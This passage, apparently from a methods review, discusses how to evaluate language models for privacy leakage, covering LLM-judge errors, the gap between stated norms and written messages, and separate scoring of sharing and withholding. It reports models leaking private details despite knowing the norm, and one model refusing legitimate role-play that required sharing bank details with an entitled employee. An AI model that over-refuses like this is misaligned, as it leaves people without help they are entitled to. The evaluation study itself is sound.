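If s and t are both 0.85, a measured rate of 26.7% corresponds to a true rate of about 17%, and the measured difference between two models is 70% of the true difference. People would have to label a sample to estimate s and t.

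The correction fails if the errors depend on which model wrote the message, as in the address confidentiality programme case, where the judge marked the untrained model's leak as safe and both trained models' safe answers as leaks. Correcting the labels would add one leak to the untrained model's total and remove one from the final model's. This would change the difference between the two models by two cases, or 0.4 points, which is as large as the measured difference (27.1% and 26.7%).

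In other published examples, the judge missed improvements. In one, a parent without custody asks for a child's school information. The untrained and fine-tuned models send the full timetable with rooms and times, while the final model mentions the timetable without those details. In another, a lawyer is asked about crime in the neighbourhood, and only the final model refuses to discuss the client's case. The judge found no leak in any of these answers, so reinforcement learning may have helped more than the scores show. However, Franchi and colleagues selected these examples, and five cases are too few to establish a rate. They conclude that readers shouldn't rely directly on the benchmark figures, especially those from an LLM judge.

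It would also be better to evaluate with a judge that had no part in training. Franchi and colleagues may have used Qwen2.5-32B both to supply the reward and to score PrivacyLens. Huang, Chen and colleagues used separate models for the two jobs, though both came from DeepSeek. They then repeated the evaluation with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and the models ranked in the same order. Four people also rated 60 of the negotiation cases, and their leakage ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.78.

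### Answering questions and writing messages

Asking models about norms would not show whether they follow them, even with a perfect judge. Shao and colleagues compared what models say about norms with how they act in the same cases. The table shows results for models from 2023 and 2024, using the ordinary prompt without extra privacy instructions.

| Model | Questions answered correctly (%) | Messages that leaked (%) |
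|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4 | 97.6 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.4 | 21.3 |

Llama-3-8B scored lowest on the questions and leaked the least. Some of its low leakage was accidental, since its messages sometimes referred the recipient to the user's notes page or said the information would be sent separately. Pointing someone to a whole page of notes could disclose more than an email would, but the information would not appear in the message being judged.

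Asking a model whether it is acceptable to share some information makes the task easier, because the question names the information, the recipient and the terms of sharing. When a model writes an email, it has to notice for itself that one detail among many shouldn't go in. Shao and colleagues found that instructions to protect privacy improved models' answers to questions much more than the messages they wrote. Strong models sometimes wrote about privacy in their reasoning but still leaked the information.

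Training on novels did not close this gap. The final Qwen3.5-9B answered 97.6% of the questions correctly but leaked information in 26.7% of its helpful messages.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that language models often favour an option because of its position in a list, and change their answers when a question is reworded. None of the nine studies they reviewed, including PrivacyLens, controlled for either effect. Researchers could vary the wording and the order of the options, and include information flows that the norms permit.

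### Scoring both sharing and withholding

Permitted flows belong in the tests of messages too. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* does this with simulated conversations in which one participant tries to obtain another's private information. There are four types, which its authors illustrate with a buyer's home address on an online marketplace:

| Who asks for the address | Does the activity require it? | Right response |
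|---|---|---|
| Another shopper, while comparing laptops | No | Withhold |
| A courier firm's employee, in the same discussion | No | Withhold |
| The retailer's marketing team, after a purchase | Yes, for delivery | Withhold |
| The delivery team, after a purchase | Yes | Share |

A participant who never shares anything gets full marks on the first three types and zero on the fourth, for an average of 75%. A single overall score would therefore make silence look fairly good. The study reports each type separately. All four language models tested shared the information in every conversation of the fourth type, but they also shared it in some conversations of the third.

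*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* claimed in an earlier abstract that better protection reduced appropriate sharing in every variant. The full text from November 2026 omits this claim but reports that participants with a sceptical disposition sometimes refused to share information with people entitled to it, so the trade-off exists in at least some conditions.

The study also carefully reports refusals separately from decisions to withhold information. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to play the characters at all, even where a university employee legitimately needed a student's bank details, because it treated the set-up as a scam. The zero on the CI-RL vignettes should also be reported separately if the program could not read the answers.

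That zero leaves a serious gap in the evidence about the model trained on novels, because vignette completion is the only score Franchi and colleagues report that directly measures whether a written message includes the information it should and none that it shouldn't.

One way to test whether the training worked is to write each case in two versions, with the same information and request but a different recipient or different terms, so that the norm permits sharing in one and forbids it in the other. A model would pass a case only if it got both versions right. A model that always shared or always withheld would score zero, and one that tossed a coin for each version would score 25% on average.

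### A procedure for a sound evaluation

1. Decide in advance how large an improvement would matter, and collect enough cases to detect it. With leakage near 27%, an unpaired comparison needs about 1,200 cases per model for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall. A paired comparison usually needs fewer.
2. Write the cases in permitted and forbidden versions, and have people who know the setting confirm which is which. Keep these cases out of training, and don't use them to choose between rewards.
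3. Train each version of the model at least three times. Include a control whose reward uses norms from the wrong book.
4. Test one unchanged model twice. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, warns that a model can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a comparison as a null test, because any difference it finds must be noise.
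5. Read a sample of the outputs before scoring them. Count unreadable answers and refusals to take part separately from leaks.
6. Choose a judge that played no part in training. Have people label a few hundred messages without knowing which model wrote them, and check whether the judge's errors differ between models.
7. Report sharing and withholding separately, with paired differences and their intervals. Treat several questions about one case as a single unit, since they tend to succeed or fail together, and publish the verdict on every case so that others can repeat the comparison.
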